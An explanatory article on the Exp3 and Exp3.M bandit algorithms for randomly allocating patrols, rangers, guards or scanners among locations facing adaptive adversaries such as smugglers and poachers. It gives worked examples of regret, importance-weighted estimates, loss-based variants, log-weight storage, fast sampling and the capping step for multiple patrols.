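# Exp3 and Exp3.M for Choosing Which Locations to Monitor Against an Adversary

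## The monitoring problem and how a defender's choices are scored

Exp3 and Exp3.M are algorithms for making the same choice repeatedly when each choice reveals only its own result. A defender with a few patrols and a long border faces such a choice every day, as do rangers searching a park for snares and administrators who can scan only some of the machines on a network. This is called a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who must keep deciding which of several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", to play and sees only what the chosen machine pays. Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", picks one option per round. Peter Auer and three colleagues published it in 2002. Uchiya, Nakamura and Kudo (2010) developed Exp3.M from it in *Algorithms for Adversarial Bandit Problems with Multiple Plays*, to pick several different options per round.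 Both algorithms choose at random, with probabilities that shift towards options that have given high rewards. Both also have a proven limit on how far they can fall behind a good fixed choice, however the rewards are generated.

### A border with K zones and k patrols

*Online Learning Methods for Border Patrol Resource Allocation*, by Klíma, Kiekintveld and Lisý, describes the simplest form of the border version. A stretch of border is divided into zones, and time into rounds of, for example, a day or an hour. In each round, one patrol goes to one zone, a number of people try to cross, and the patrol catches those who picked its zone. The commander learns nothing about traffic in the other zones. The setup is much the same with more patrols. K is the number of zones, k is the number of patrols, each in a different zone, and T is the number of rounds.

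Suppose first that the patrols follow a deterministic rule. It may be fixed, such as "always zones 1 and 2", or depend on past results, such as "go back to the zones with the most arrests so far". Smugglers who know the rule can work out where the patrols will be. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, show how a smuggler can exploit this against a single patrol. The smuggler crosses at zone 2 whenever the patrol is in zone 1, and at zone 1 whenever the patrol is anywhere else. The patrol never catches anyone. But since all T crossings used one of two zones, at least T/2 went through the busier one, and a patrol that stayed there would have stopped them all. The same strategy works against k patrols if the smuggler uses k + 1 zones, since at least one of those is always empty. Patrols fixed in the k most used of those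 zones would have caught at least k/(k + 1) of the crossings. With two patrols and 300 rounds, that means at least 200 missed arrests.

A random choice removes the smuggler's advantage. If the defender has six zones and two patrols and makes every pair of zones equally likely, each zone has a patrol with probability 1/3, and a smuggler who cannot see the current draw faces the same risk wherever he crosses. Over 300 rounds with one crossing each, the defender can expect about 100 arrests. But if a careless smuggler uses zone 4 in every round, equal probabilities still yield about 100 arrests, while a permanent patrol there would make 300. The defender therefore wants to keep choosing at random but give higher probability to zones where patrols have made arrests (exploitation), while leaving some chance of checking every other zone (exploration). Klíma and colleagues describe how a defender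 who doesn't explore develops "blind spots" in zones that were once quiet.

### Rewards, attackers and feedback

A *location* can be a border zone, a park cell or a network node. Bandit papers call locations arms. In each round, the defender checks k different locations, which form the *monitored set*. Each location has a *reward* in each round, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the value of what a check there finds or would have found.

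Much of the bandit literature treats rewards as stochastic, meaning that each location has a fixed but unknown probability distribution and every round's reward is drawn independently from it. This suits traffic that follows habit, and Klíma and colleagues note that their border problem closely resembles the stochastic one if crossers choose zones with the same probabilities every day. Adversarial rewards need not follow any distribution. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a rigged casino whose owner sets the payout of every machine in every round to any value between 0 and 1. Xu, Tran-Thanh and Jennings (2016), in *Playing Repeated Security Games with No Prior Knowledge*, assume adversarial rewards for patrols because attackers adapt. They add that even when attackers do not adapt, a defender usually knows too little about their motives, or about conditions on the ground, to write down a distribution.

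An adversarial attacker may fix the whole sequence of attacks before the first round, which bandit papers call an oblivious adversary. A *reactive attacker* chooses each attack based on what the defender did in earlier rounds. The difference hardly matters if the defender's rule is deterministic, because the attacker can simulate the rule beforehand and plan accordingly, but it matters a great deal if the defender randomises. Both kinds of attacker must act without seeing the defender's current random choice. Xu and colleagues let the attacker see the full history but have both sides move simultaneously.

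The problem also depends on what the defender learns after each round. *Regret in Online Combinatorial Optimization* (Audibert, Bubeck and Lugosi, 2012) distinguishes three kinds of feedback. With full information, the defender sees the result for every location. With *semi-bandit feedback*, the defender sees a separate result for each chosen location only, and with bandit feedback, only the total for the chosen set. Exp3.M needs semi-bandit feedback, which patrols provide if each files its own report.

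The table shows six rounds on a border with five zones and two patrols. A 1 means someone crossed at that zone in that round.

| Round | Zone 1 | Zone 2 | Zone 3 | Zone 4 | Zone 5 | Monitored set | Reward obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3, 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2, 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2, 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 5 | 1 |
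| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2, 4 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | | 5 |

*Regret* is the total reward of the best fixed monitored set in hindsight, minus the total the defender obtained. The best fixed set consists of the k zones with the largest column sums, so finding it requires no search over possible sets. Here those are zones 2 and 5, whose sums total 4 + 3 = 7. The defender obtained 5, so the regret is 2.

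The defender is measured against the best fixed set of locations, which would have made 7 arrests, rather than against perfect foresight, which would have made all ten. Xu and colleagues explain that a defender can learn the best fixed set from past rounds, but no method can learn the best changing plan, because an attacker can make each move independent of everything before it. This benchmark is lenient, so a defender can have zero regret and still miss most crossers. If crossers spread themselves evenly over five zones, for example, the best fixed pair catches only two in five. Regret can also be negative, since a defender who moves at the right moments can beat every fixed set.

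The defender in the table could not have done this sum because it saw only 12 of the 30 entries, and only two of those were in zone 5. Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence (2015), in *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit*, point out that calculating regret generally requires an oracle who knows the best option, so researchers can compute it only in simulation. In the field, theory puts a bound on regret, but nobody measures it. The figure of 7 also assumes that the crossings would have been the same if patrols had been in zones 2 and 5 from the first day. That is doubtful with a reactive attacker, which is why Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call the meaning of regret ambiguous in that case.

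### Choosing locations and rounds

A location should be a place that one patrol can check in one round and whose findings are recorded separately. Within that limit, the defender can define locations in many ways. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) forecasts poaching in two Ugandan national parks, Murchison Falls (about 5,000 square kilometres) and Queen Elizabeth (about 2,500), using cells of one square kilometre and periods of one month. Such small cells locate snares precisely but leave a learning defender with few visits to each cell. If rangers could check 50 cells a month in Murchison Falls and chose them evenly, they would visit a given cell once every 100 months on average. Older records also become less useful. Kong and colleagues train on only the latest three years of records or less, because staffing, prices and land use change.

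Dividing an area more coarsely keeps the number of locations manageable. *Online Learning of Strategic Defense against Ecological Adversaries under Partial Observability* (Purathekandy and Subramani, 2026), which studies how to guard farms against elephants in South India, divides the boundary between forest and farmland into 57 segments and simulates 100 rounds of ten days each. However, a guard misses more when covering a longer segment. *Adaptive Policies for Perimeter Surveillance Problems* (Grant, Leslie and colleagues, 2018) includes this effect in its model of searchers along a line. Each searcher becomes less effective as their stretch grows, so the best plan may assign each one a single cell.

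Shorter rounds give the defender more draws to learn from, but each round must be long enough for any patrol to reach any location and report back before the next draw. Long rounds risk violating the theory's assumption that the attacker acts without knowing which locations are currently monitored. If a guard stands at the same post for ten days, an attacker could find out where he is on the first day and use another route on the second. A defender who suspects that attackers can discover the posts in this way should shorten the rounds or redraw the posts within them.

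### Putting catches on a scale from 0 to 1

In each round of Klíma and colleagues' experiments, ten people try to cross, and all ten may pick the same zone. Dividing the number of arrests in each zone by ten keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so three arrests count as 0.3 and a regret of 4 corresponds to 40 arrests.

On a real border nobody knows the largest possible catch, so the defender has to choose a ceiling B and score a catch of N people as min(N, B)/B. If B is 100 and patrols rarely catch more than three people, nearly every reward is 0.03 or less and the algorithm's probabilities barely move. With B at 3, a party of twelve counts the same as a party of three, and the regret bound then concerns the clipped score and not the number of arrests. Past records are the best guide. The defender should settle on B before the first round and leave it alone, because a scale that follows the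 largest catch so far would make an arrest in the first week count for more than the same arrest in the thirtieth.

Scores that can go below zero need a shift as well. Audibert and colleagues note that scores in any range from α to β can be rescaled to the range 0 to 1 when every possible choice contains the same number of locations, k. Replacing each score x with (x − α)/(β − α) subtracts kα from every set's total before dividing, so the ranking of sets doesn't change. This no longer works if the defender sends two patrols on some days and four on others.

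The scale applies to each location separately, so the total for a round can reach k. Exp3.M uses each location's reward without dividing it by k. A defender who runs ordinary Exp3 with each set of locations as a single arm must divide the set's total by k, as Uchiya and colleagues note. That approach scales badly because five guards on 57 segments can occupy 4,187,106 different sets.

### From security payoffs to bandit rewards

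Locations also differ in what is at stake. Security researchers usually describe this with two payoffs for each location i: cᵢ, what the defender gets if an attack comes while the location has cover, and dᵢ, what the defender gets if it comes without cover. Xu and colleagues put both between −0.5 and 0.5 and assume that cover always helps, so that cᵢ is larger than dᵢ. Let vᵢ be 1 if location i is in the monitored set and 0 if not, and let aᵢ be 1 if the attacker strikes there. The defender's utility in a round is

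U(v, a) = Σ vᵢaᵢcᵢ + Σ (1 − vᵢ)aᵢdᵢ.

Collecting the terms that contain vᵢ gives

U(v, a) = Σ vᵢaᵢ(cᵢ − dᵢ) + Σ aᵢdᵢ = v·r + C(a).

Here rᵢ = aᵢ(cᵢ − dᵢ) is the reward at location i, which lies between 0 and 1 as the algorithms require, and v·r is the sum of rewards over the monitored set. The remainder, C(a) = Σ aᵢdᵢ, is the defender's utility from the same attacks if no location were monitored, and it does not contain v. Two monitored sets facing the same attacks therefore differ in utility by exactly as much as they differ in summed reward, so maximising reward against fixed attacks also maximises utility, and regret is the same whether it is measured in reward or utility.

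The formula also values each location by the difference a patrol makes there, which may have little to do with how precious the place is. Suppose poaching at a waterhole causes a loss of 0.4 without a patrol, but a patrol that meets the poachers turns the loss into a gain of 0.1. The reward is 0.1 − (−0.4) = 0.5. In dense woodland, poaching may cause the same loss of 0.4, but rangers usually arrive too late and reduce it only to 0.3. The reward there is −0.3 − (−0.4) = 0.1, a fifth of the reward at the waterhole.

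All this depends on the attacks staying the same whichever set the defender chooses. Suppose poachers stay away from the waterhole if rangers are there in every round, but come in every round if rangers are there only half the time. Under constant guard, the defender's reward and utility are both zero because there is nobody to catch. Under the half-time guard, the average reward is 0.25 per round, but the average utility is 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15. The half-time guard therefore has the higher reward but the lower utility. The −0.4 comes from C(a), which is not part of the algorithm's feedback.

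Evidence from Uganda suggests that a defender's choices can affect C(a) over many rounds, although Xu and colleagues describe it as beyond the control of any algorithm. Their description is true within a single round, since both sides have already committed. *Game Theory on the Ground* (2020) analyses patrol records from Queen Elizabeth National Park and finds that past detections of illegal activity, where rangers remove the snares, are associated with less poaching in the next period. The effect is stronger than that of patrol effort alone, plausibly because poachers seldom see rangers but do notice a missing snare. Kong and colleagues add that some of the activity moves to neighbouring cells. Cho (2020), in *An Adversarial Bandit Framework for Perimeter Protection*, models people who each decide how much illicit activity to carry out, knowing that a searcher using an algorithm like Exp3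 may look into their sector. A defender facing such people can still run the algorithm, but a rising count of arrests would not prove that harm is falling.

### Attacks that patrols miss

A patrol may miss attacks in the cell it is monitoring. Grant and colleagues model attacks in each cell as arriving at random at an average rate λ, with the searcher detecting each one independently with probability q. The average number detected is then λq, and the detection counts depend on λ and q only through this product. If zone A averages six crossings per round with a detection probability of 0.3, and zone B averages three with a probability of 0.8, a patrol detects an average of 1.8 people in A and 2.4 in B. The learned probability of patrolling B will therefore tend to be higher, although A has twice the traffic.

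Whether this is an error depends on the defender's goal. A defender who wants arrests is right to prefer B, and correcting for detection would send patrols to a place where most people cross undetected. A defender who wants to know where people cross should divide each count by q, if q is known. Grant and colleagues consider both a defender who knows the detection probabilities from experience and one who knows only how they depend on factors such as visibility and a searcher's speed, and must estimate the rest.

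Both purposes suffer when q varies with how the patrol works. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) calls the noise in ranger records one-sided: a recorded snare proves that poaching took place, but finding nothing is weak evidence of its absence if the rangers walked only a short way through the cell. The share of patrols that find something rises with the distance walked. If rangers search familiar cells for a whole day and unfamiliar ones for an hour, the unfamiliar cells will appear to have less poaching, and an algorithm using these records will send fewer patrols there. Keeping the effort per check roughly equal across locations removes most of this problem. A uniformly low detection probability does less harm because it shrinks all rewards in proportion, which slows learning but leaves the ranking of locations unchanged.

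### Damage that nobody can trace

Farmers whose fields border a forest know in the morning that elephants have eaten their crops, but they may not know where the herd came in. Purathekandy and Subramani designed HERDS, an algorithm for posting guards, to handle this problem. Guards report the elephants they turn back, and the algorithm gets a single figure for the total crop loss across all unguarded segments of the border.

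In an example with four segments and one guard, the guard stands at segment 1 and the farmers lose 300 kg. The herd may have come through segment 2, 3 or 4, and the defender's record is the same in each case. HERDS divides such a loss equally among the unguarded segments, here 100 kg each. If the herd uses segment 2 every time, the guard alternates between segments 1 and 3, and the farmers lose 300 kg each round, the totals for segments 1 to 4 after two rounds are 100, 200, 100 and 200 kg. The totals for segments 2 and 4 stay equal for as long as the guard keeps alternating, although no elephant has ever used segment 4. Posting the guard at segment 2 would show which of the two the herd uses, provided the herd kept to the same segment. If the herd changes segments, a drop in losses may come from the guard or from the change.

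Wrong attributions distort the rewards through dᵢ, the loss from an attack on segment i when it is unguarded. Suppose raids through segment 2 destroy 270 kg and raids through segment 4 destroy 30 kg on the same night. An equal split among three unguarded segments assigns 100 kg to each. The reward for stopping a raid at segment 4 is then more than three times the amount saved, while the reward at segment 2 is little more than a third of the amount saved. In the paper's simulations, the estimates did identify segments near water and valuable crops. However, the guards in those simulations moved around a lot, and an equal split cannot distinguish between two segments that are always unguarded at the same time.

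A defender can avoid the problem by scoring only what the guards find, multiplied by values fixed in advance. Total damage is still useful as a separate check on C(a). When catches fall, attackers are probably giving up if damage falls too, but have probably found another way in if it does not.

The defender loses information in a different way when patrols report only a combined total, such as how many people two patrols caught together but not how many each caught. Exp3.M cannot use such totals because it needs a separate reward for every monitored location. Other algorithms can, by comparing the totals of overlapping sets. Audibert and colleagues show that with separate reports, the best achievable regret grows in proportion to √(kKT). With only totals, the best general bound they discuss grows, apart from a logarithmic factor, as k√k·√(KT), which is k times as large. Cohen, Hazan and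 Koren (2017), in *Tight Bounds for Bandit Combinatorial Optimization*, proved that regret must grow this fast in some problems, including finding the fastest path through a network. *Top-k Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2019) notes that such results depend on limiting which sets may be chosen, so regret could grow more slowly for a defender who may pick any k locations. With a single patrol, the two kinds of report are the same, since the total is that location's own reward.

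## Monitoring one location per round with Exp3

A defender with a single patrol, guard or scanner can use Exp3 directly. The algorithm keeps a positive *weight* for each location, and locations with higher weights are more likely to be checked next. *Gambling in a rigged casino* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1995) presented a first version at a conference. The standard form comes from the journal article *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002). Attackers can use Exp3 too. In *Adversarial Online Learning with Variable Plays in the Pursuit-Evasion Game* (Wang and Masoud, 2021), a hacker uses it to choose which vehicle or roadside sensor to compromise, while the defender scans several sensors at once with a variant of Exp3.M.

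### The steps of a round

Before the first round, the defender chooses an *exploration rate* γ, above 0 and at most 1, and gives every location a weight of 1. Each round then goes as follows.

1. Compute the *coverage probability* of every location i, which is the chance of checking it this round: pᵢ = (1 − γ)·wᵢ/(w₁ + … + w_K) + γ/K.
2. Draw one location at random with these probabilities and check it.
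3. Divide the reward found there by the location's probability, x̂ᵢ = xᵢ/pᵢ. Set x̂ to 0 for every other location.
4. Multiply each location's weight by exp(γx̂ᵢ/K). Since exp(0) = 1, only the checked location's weight can change.

Step 1 divides a share 1 − γ of the probability in proportion to the weights and splits the remaining γ equally among all K locations, so each location's probability is at least γ/K. This minimum prevents the blind spots that develop when a defender stops exploring.

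The division in step 3 corrects for how often the defender visits each site. Suppose each of two sites has one poacher in every round, and the defender visits site A with probability 0.5 and site B with probability 0.1. Over 100 rounds, the defender can expect about 50 catches at A and 10 at B, although the sites are equally busy. Each catch at A counts as 1/0.5 = 2 and each catch at B as 1/0.1 = 10, so both totals come to about 100.

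In an example with four locations and γ = 0.2, all weights start at 1, so each location has probability 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.25. The defender draws location 2 and makes a catch worth 1, so the estimated reward is 1/0.25 = 4 and location 2's weight becomes exp(0.2 × 4/4) = 1.221. The weights now sum to 4.221. In the next round, location 2 has probability 0.8 × 1.221/4.221 + 0.05 = 0.281, and the others have 0.8 × 1/4.221 + 0.05 = 0.240 each. The table continues the example for three more rounds.

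| Round | Location checked | Reward | Estimate | Weights afterwards (locations 1 to 4) | Probabilities for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4.00 | 1, 1.221, 1, 1 | 0.240, 0.281, 0.240, 0.240 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1.221, 1, 1 | 0.240, 0.281, 0.240, 0.240 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4.18 | 1, 1.221, 1, 1.232 | 0.230, 0.269, 0.230, 0.271 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.18 | 1.115, 1.221, 1, 1.232 | 0.245, 0.264, 0.225, 0.266 |

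The empty check of location 3 in round 2 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so location 3 is still as likely to be chosen as location 1, which has not been checked yet. Locations 2 and 4 each have one catch, but location 4 ends with a slightly higher probability because it was less likely to be chosen when its catch came.

### Accuracy of the estimates

The number x̂ᵢ is an *importance-weighted estimate* of the reward at location i. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over the random draw equals the true reward. At the start of a round, the weights have already determined pᵢ, and the attacker has committed to xᵢ without seeing the draw. The defender checks location i with probability pᵢ and records xᵢ/pᵢ, and otherwise records 0, so

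E[x̂ᵢ] = pᵢ·(xᵢ/pᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ)·0
= xᵢ.

This holds for every location in every round, including those the defender does not check, but only if pᵢ is the probability the defender actually used. Suppose Exp3 assigns location 2 a probability of 0.25, but the commander also sends the patrol there after tip-offs, which raises the true probability to 0.5. If the defender still divides by 0.25, the estimate averages 0.5 × x/0.25 = 2x, twice the true reward. A defender should therefore store each round's probabilities at the time of the draw and leave checks made for other reasons out of the update.

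An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one round. Its variance is

E[x̂ᵢ²] − xᵢ² = pᵢ·(xᵢ/pᵢ)² − xᵢ² = xᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ,

which grows roughly as 1/pᵢ when pᵢ is small. For a location with a reward of 1, the variance is 3 at a probability of 0.25, 19 at 0.05 and 99 at 0.01. At 0.05, the estimate is 0 in nineteen rounds out of twenty on average and 20 in the other.

Because each location is monitored with probability at least γ/K, no estimate can exceed K/γ, which is 20 in the example. The exponent γx̂ᵢ/K therefore never exceeds 1, so a single catch can multiply a weight by at most e, or about 2.72, even at the location least likely to be monitored.

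However, the floor does not make individual runs reliable. The γ that suits a long run is small, roughly proportional to 1/√T, so the floor is low and the variance at neglected locations can be large. Auer and colleagues estimate that regret is of order √T on average but might reach order T^(3/4) in a single run. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, those are 100 and 1,000. In the same article, they present Exp3.P, a modified algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimates of rarely checked locations and keeps regret small with high probability.

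### The bound on regret

If the defender knows T and sets γ accordingly, the expected regret of Exp3 is at most

2.63√(TK ln K),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This holds for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1. With four locations and 1,000 rounds the bound is 196, or about 0.2 per round. With 100,000 rounds it is 1,958, or about 0.02 per round.

Auer and colleagues also prove a bound that is tighter when catches are rare. If the defender knows in advance that no location's total reward will exceed g, then g can replace T in both the bound and the formula for γ. In the example with 1,000 rounds, the bound falls from 196 to 62 if the defender knows that no location's total reward will exceed 100.

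The 1995 paper had only a weaker bound, of order T^(2/3)(K ln K)^(1/3). For four locations and 1,000 rounds, that bound is 421. That version of Exp3 ran an existing algorithm, Hedge, as a subroutine. Hedge needs the reward of every location in every round, so Exp3 gave it zero for each unchecked location and x/p, multiplied by γ/K, for the checked one. It also had a second parameter, which set how strongly Hedge responded to rewards. Fixing that parameter at one particular value gives the 2002 algorithm, so the better bound came mainly from a sharper proof, which took into account that very large estimates are also very unlikely.

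### Updating on losses instead of rewards

Exp3 also has a version that uses losses instead of rewards. The loss at a location is ℓᵢ = 1 − xᵢ, so a full catch has a loss of 0 and an empty check has a loss of 1. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (Sato and Ito, 2025) presents this version without an exploration rate. The defender chooses each location with probability equal to its share of the total weight, pᵢ = wᵢ/(w₁ + … + w_K), then multiplies the checked location's weight by exp(−ηℓᵢ/pᵢ), where the learning rate η controls the step size. With η = √(2 ln K/(KT)), the expected regret is at most √2·√(TK ln K), just over half the bound for the reward version. For four locations and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 105.

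The reward version raises a location's weight after a catch, while the loss version lowers it after anything less than a full catch. Suppose the four weights are equal again and η = 0.05, which equals γ/K in the earlier example. If the defender checks location 2 and finds nothing, the estimated loss is 1/0.25 = 4 and the weight falls to exp(−0.2) = 0.819. The probability of checking location 2 then drops to 0.214, and the others rise to 0.262. A full catch would leave all the weights unchanged.

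This difference explains why the loss version doesn't need a floor. When the reward version overestimates a location's reward, it moves probability from the other locations to that one, so the defender has fewer chances to discover that another is better. When the loss version overestimates a location's loss, it moves probability to the other locations, and the defender soon finds out whether they are any better. In the proof for rewards, Auer and colleagues use the inequality exp(z) ≤ 1 + z + (e − 2)z² only for z up to 1, and the floor keeps the exponent within that limit. The proof for losses uses exp(−z) ≤ 1 − z + z²/2, which holds for every positive z, so it needs no limit on the estimated losses.

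The loss version is less suitable when catches are rare. Suppose every check yields a reward of 0.1. If the defender checks a location with probability 0.25, its estimated reward has a variance of 0.03 by the variance formula. The loss is 0.9, and its estimate has a variance of 2.43, 81 times as large. Most of the change in the weights then comes from which locations the defender happened to check. The loss bound also stays at 105 however rare catches are, whereas the reward bound falls to 62 if the defender knows that no location can yield more than 100 in 1,000 rounds. The reward version has the lower bound if the defender can be sure that the best location's total will stay below about 29% of T.

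The loss version also has no guaranteed minimum rate of checks. Suppose the defender checks a location whose probability has fallen to 0.01 and finds nothing. With η = 0.05, the estimated loss is 100 and the weight shrinks by a factor of exp(−5), or 0.0067. The new probability is about 0.00007, or one check in nearly 15,000 rounds. It can recover only as the other weights fall, and Sato and Ito show that the total weight falls by at most a share η per round. The probability therefore takes at least 98 rounds to return to 0.01, even if every check elsewhere finds nothing. An attacker who moved there in the meantime would face almost no risk. The reward version with γ = 0.2 would keep checking the same location at least once every 20 rounds on average.

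A defender can restore the floor by mixing γ/K into the loss version's probabilities. This adds at most about γ per round to the expected regret, or 20 over 1,000 rounds for γ = 0.02. Another remedy is implicit exploration, which adds a small constant to the probability before dividing the observed loss by it. The reward version is the more natural starting point for patrols, where catches are usually rare and an unwatched location is dangerous. The loss version fits better where most checks find something.

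### Storing the weights

Repeatedly multiplying the weights eventually produces numbers that a computer cannot store. In standard double precision, the largest number is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, or exp(709.8). With K = 4 and γ = 0.2, the logarithm of a location's weight rises by an average of 0.05 per round if its reward is 1 every round, so the weight overflows after about 14,200 rounds. A ranger team would never run that many rounds, but a scanner that checks once a minute would reach that number within ten days. In the loss version, weights shrink instead, and a weight that the computer rounds to zero stays at zero.

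The solution is to store the logarithm of each weight, Lᵢ = ln wᵢ. The update in step 4 then becomes an addition, Lᵢ + γx̂ᵢ/K. To compute the probabilities, the defender finds the largest logarithm M and uses

pᵢ = (1 − γ)·exp(Lᵢ − M)/(exp(L₁ − M) + … + exp(L_K − M)) + γ/K.

Subtracting M from every logarithm divides every weight by the same number, which leaves their shares unchanged. Suppose the logarithms are 1,000, 998, 990 and 990. A computer cannot evaluate exp(1,000), but after subtraction the four values are 1, 0.135, 0.00005 and 0.00005, and the probabilities with γ = 0.2 are 0.755, 0.145, 0.050 and 0.050. Very small values may still round to zero, but the error does not carry over to later rounds, because the stored logarithms keep each location's exact relative weight.

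### Drawing quickly from many locations

The simplest way to draw a location is to add up all the weights, pick a random number between zero and the total, and go down the list until the running sum passes it. This takes time proportional to K. For the 57 boundary segments in the elephant study, it takes a fraction of a second, which is fast enough for planning patrols. A faster method can matter for an automated system that chooses among a million files or network addresses thousands of times a second.

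Sato and Ito describe a faster method that stores the weights in a binary tree. Each location is a leaf, and each branching point stores the sum of the weights below it. After round 1 of the earlier example, the weights are 1, 1.221, 1 and 1. The top of the tree stores 4.221, its left branch stores 2.221 for locations 1 and 2, and its right branch stores 2 for locations 3 and 4. If the random number is 1.7, the search goes left because 1.7 is less than 2.221. It then picks location 2 because 1.7 is greater than location 1's weight of 1. After the check, the defender updates only the sums on the path from location 2 to the top. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of K, so a million locations need about 20 levels. The probabilities are the same as in ordinary Exp3, so the regret bound is too. Sato and Ito write the method for losses, but it also works for rewards. The defender picks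 a location uniformly at random with probability γ and otherwise draws from the tree.

Another method takes constant expected time per round, however many locations there are. It uses the older alias method, which divides the total weight into K equal bins with at most two locations in each. Suppose four locations have weights of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. Each bin then holds a weight of 1. The first bin contains 0.4 from location 1 and 0.6 from location 4, and the second contains 0.8 from location 2 and 0.2 from location 3. The third holds the remaining 1 from location 3, and the fourth holds the remaining 1 from location 4. To draw a location, the computer picks a bin at random and then picks a location from that bin in proportion to its weight there. Location 4 is chosen with probability (0.6 + 1)/4 = 0.4, which matches its share of the total weight.

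Building the bins takes time proportional to K, so rebuilding them after every check would save no time. Sato and Ito rebuild them once every K rounds and correct for weight changes in between. If location 4's weight has fallen from 1.6 to 1.2 since the last rebuild, the computer accepts a draw of location 4 with probability 1.2/1.6 = 0.75 and otherwise draws again. Sato and Ito prove that selecting a location takes fewer than 7.39 attempts on average, provided T is at least 2K ln K. For shorter runs, the regret bound exceeds T, so it guarantees nothing anyway. With a million locations, the condition requires about 28 million rounds, which a system making 1,000 checks a second completes in under eight hours. To avoid a pause at each rebuild, the computer can prepare the next set of bins in the background while it draws from the current one.

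The correction works only because weights in the loss version never rise. In the reward version, a weight can exceed its value at the last rebuild, which would make the acceptance probability greater than 1. The tree is therefore the better choice for a defender who uses rewards. It is also easier to program and needs only one random number per draw. Sato and Ito's code for both methods uses raw weights for clarity, but they warn that practical use requires logarithms or, for the bins, regular rescaling.

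Some defenders may want to choose any point in an area rather than one of K fixed locations. *Efficient Online Proportional Sampling with Applications to Smoothed Online Learning* (Mirfakhar, Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2026) extends fast sampling to this case, as long as the attacker cannot place the boundaries between high-reward and low-reward regions too precisely.

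## Monitoring several locations per round with Exp3.M

A defender with k patrols could keep using Exp3 by treating every possible monitored set as one arm. With 20 locations and four patrols, Exp3 would keep a weight for each of 4,845 sets. A computer can easily store that many weights, but the defender would learn very slowly. Suppose the patrols check locations 2, 7, 11 and 15 and make only one catch, worth 1, at location 7. The set's total, divided by four, is 0.25, and Exp3 raises the weight of that set alone. The other 968 sets that contain location 7 keep their old weights. With one round a day, trying every set once would take more than 13 years, although four patrols can visit all 20 locations in five days.

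The regret bound is correspondingly weak. Uchiya and colleagues calculate it as 2.63k√(TN ln N), where N is the number of sets. For 4,845 sets and 1,000 rounds, it is about 67,000, but four patrols can collect at most 4,000 in that time. The bound exceeds the largest possible total for the first 284,000 rounds or so, which is nearly 780 years of daily patrols.

Exp3.M keeps a single list of K weights for all the patrols. It turns the weights into a coverage probability for every location, then draws k different locations together so that each is chosen with exactly its coverage probability. Giving each patrol its own copy of Exp3 would also keep the number of weights small, and Burtini and colleagues mention algorithms that split the problem up along these lines. But independent copies would learn to favour the same locations, and sending two patrols to the busiest crossing leaves another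 crossing unmonitored.

### The steps of a round

The coverage probabilities must sum to k because Exp3.M checks k locations in every round. Multiplying Exp3's probabilities by k gives the right sum, but it can raise the probability of a location with a large weight above 1. With k = 2, for example, an Exp3 probability of 0.6 would become 1.2. To prevent this, Exp3.M limits large weights before computing the probabilities, a step called *capping*.

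All weights start at 1, as in Exp3, and the defender chooses an exploration rate γ below 1. Each round then goes as follows.

1. Add up the weights to get W, and compute c = (1/k − γ/K)/(1 − γ). If the largest weight is at least cW, find the cap α and use α this round in place of every weight that is α or more. Call the resulting weights w′ᵢ. If the largest weight is below cW, w′ᵢ is simply wᵢ.
2. Compute the coverage probabilities pᵢ = k[(1 − γ)·w′ᵢ/(w′₁ + … + w′_K) + γ/K].
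3. Draw k different locations with these probabilities and check them.
4. Set x̂ᵢ = xᵢ/pᵢ for every checked location and x̂ᵢ = 0 for the others.
5. Multiply the weight of every location that was not capped by exp(kγx̂ᵢ/K). Capped locations keep the weight they had before step 1.

The number c is the largest share of the total weight that a location can have without its coverage exceeding 1. It comes from writing s for the share in the formula of step 2, setting k[(1 − γ)s + γ/K] equal to 1 and solving for s. The cap has to bring every oversized location down to exactly this share. If m locations are capped and the remaining weights sum to R, then

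α/(mα + R) = c, so α = cR/(1 − mc).

With five locations, two patrols, γ = 0.2 and weights of 5.85, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the largest allowed share is c = (0.5 − 0.04)/0.8 = 0.575. Location 1 has a share of 5.85/9.85 = 0.594, which exceeds c and would give it a coverage of 1.03 without a cap. The other four weights sum to 4, so its weight is capped at α = 0.575 × 4/0.425 = 5.41, which makes its coverage exactly 1. Each of the other locations then has a share of 1/9.41 = 0.106 and a coverage of 2 × (0.8 × 0.106 + 0.04) = 0.25.

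One patrol is therefore certain to go to location 1, and the other goes to one of the remaining four. Suppose the second patrol goes to location 3 and makes a catch worth 1. The estimated reward is 1/0.25 = 4, and the exponent is 2 × 0.2 × 4/5 = 0.32, so the weight of location 3 is multiplied by exp(0.32), or about 1.38. The weight of location 1 stays at 5.85 whatever the first patrol finds there.

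| Location | Weight | Weight used this round | Coverage | Weight afterwards | Coverage in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.85 | 5.41 | 1 | 5.85 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 0.295 |
| 2, 4 and 5 | 1 each | 1 each | 0.25 each | 1 each | 0.236 each |

The catch at location 3 raised the total weight enough that location 1 is now just below the limit, so no location needs a cap in the next round. There is a chance of about one in 209 that neither patrol will go to location 1.

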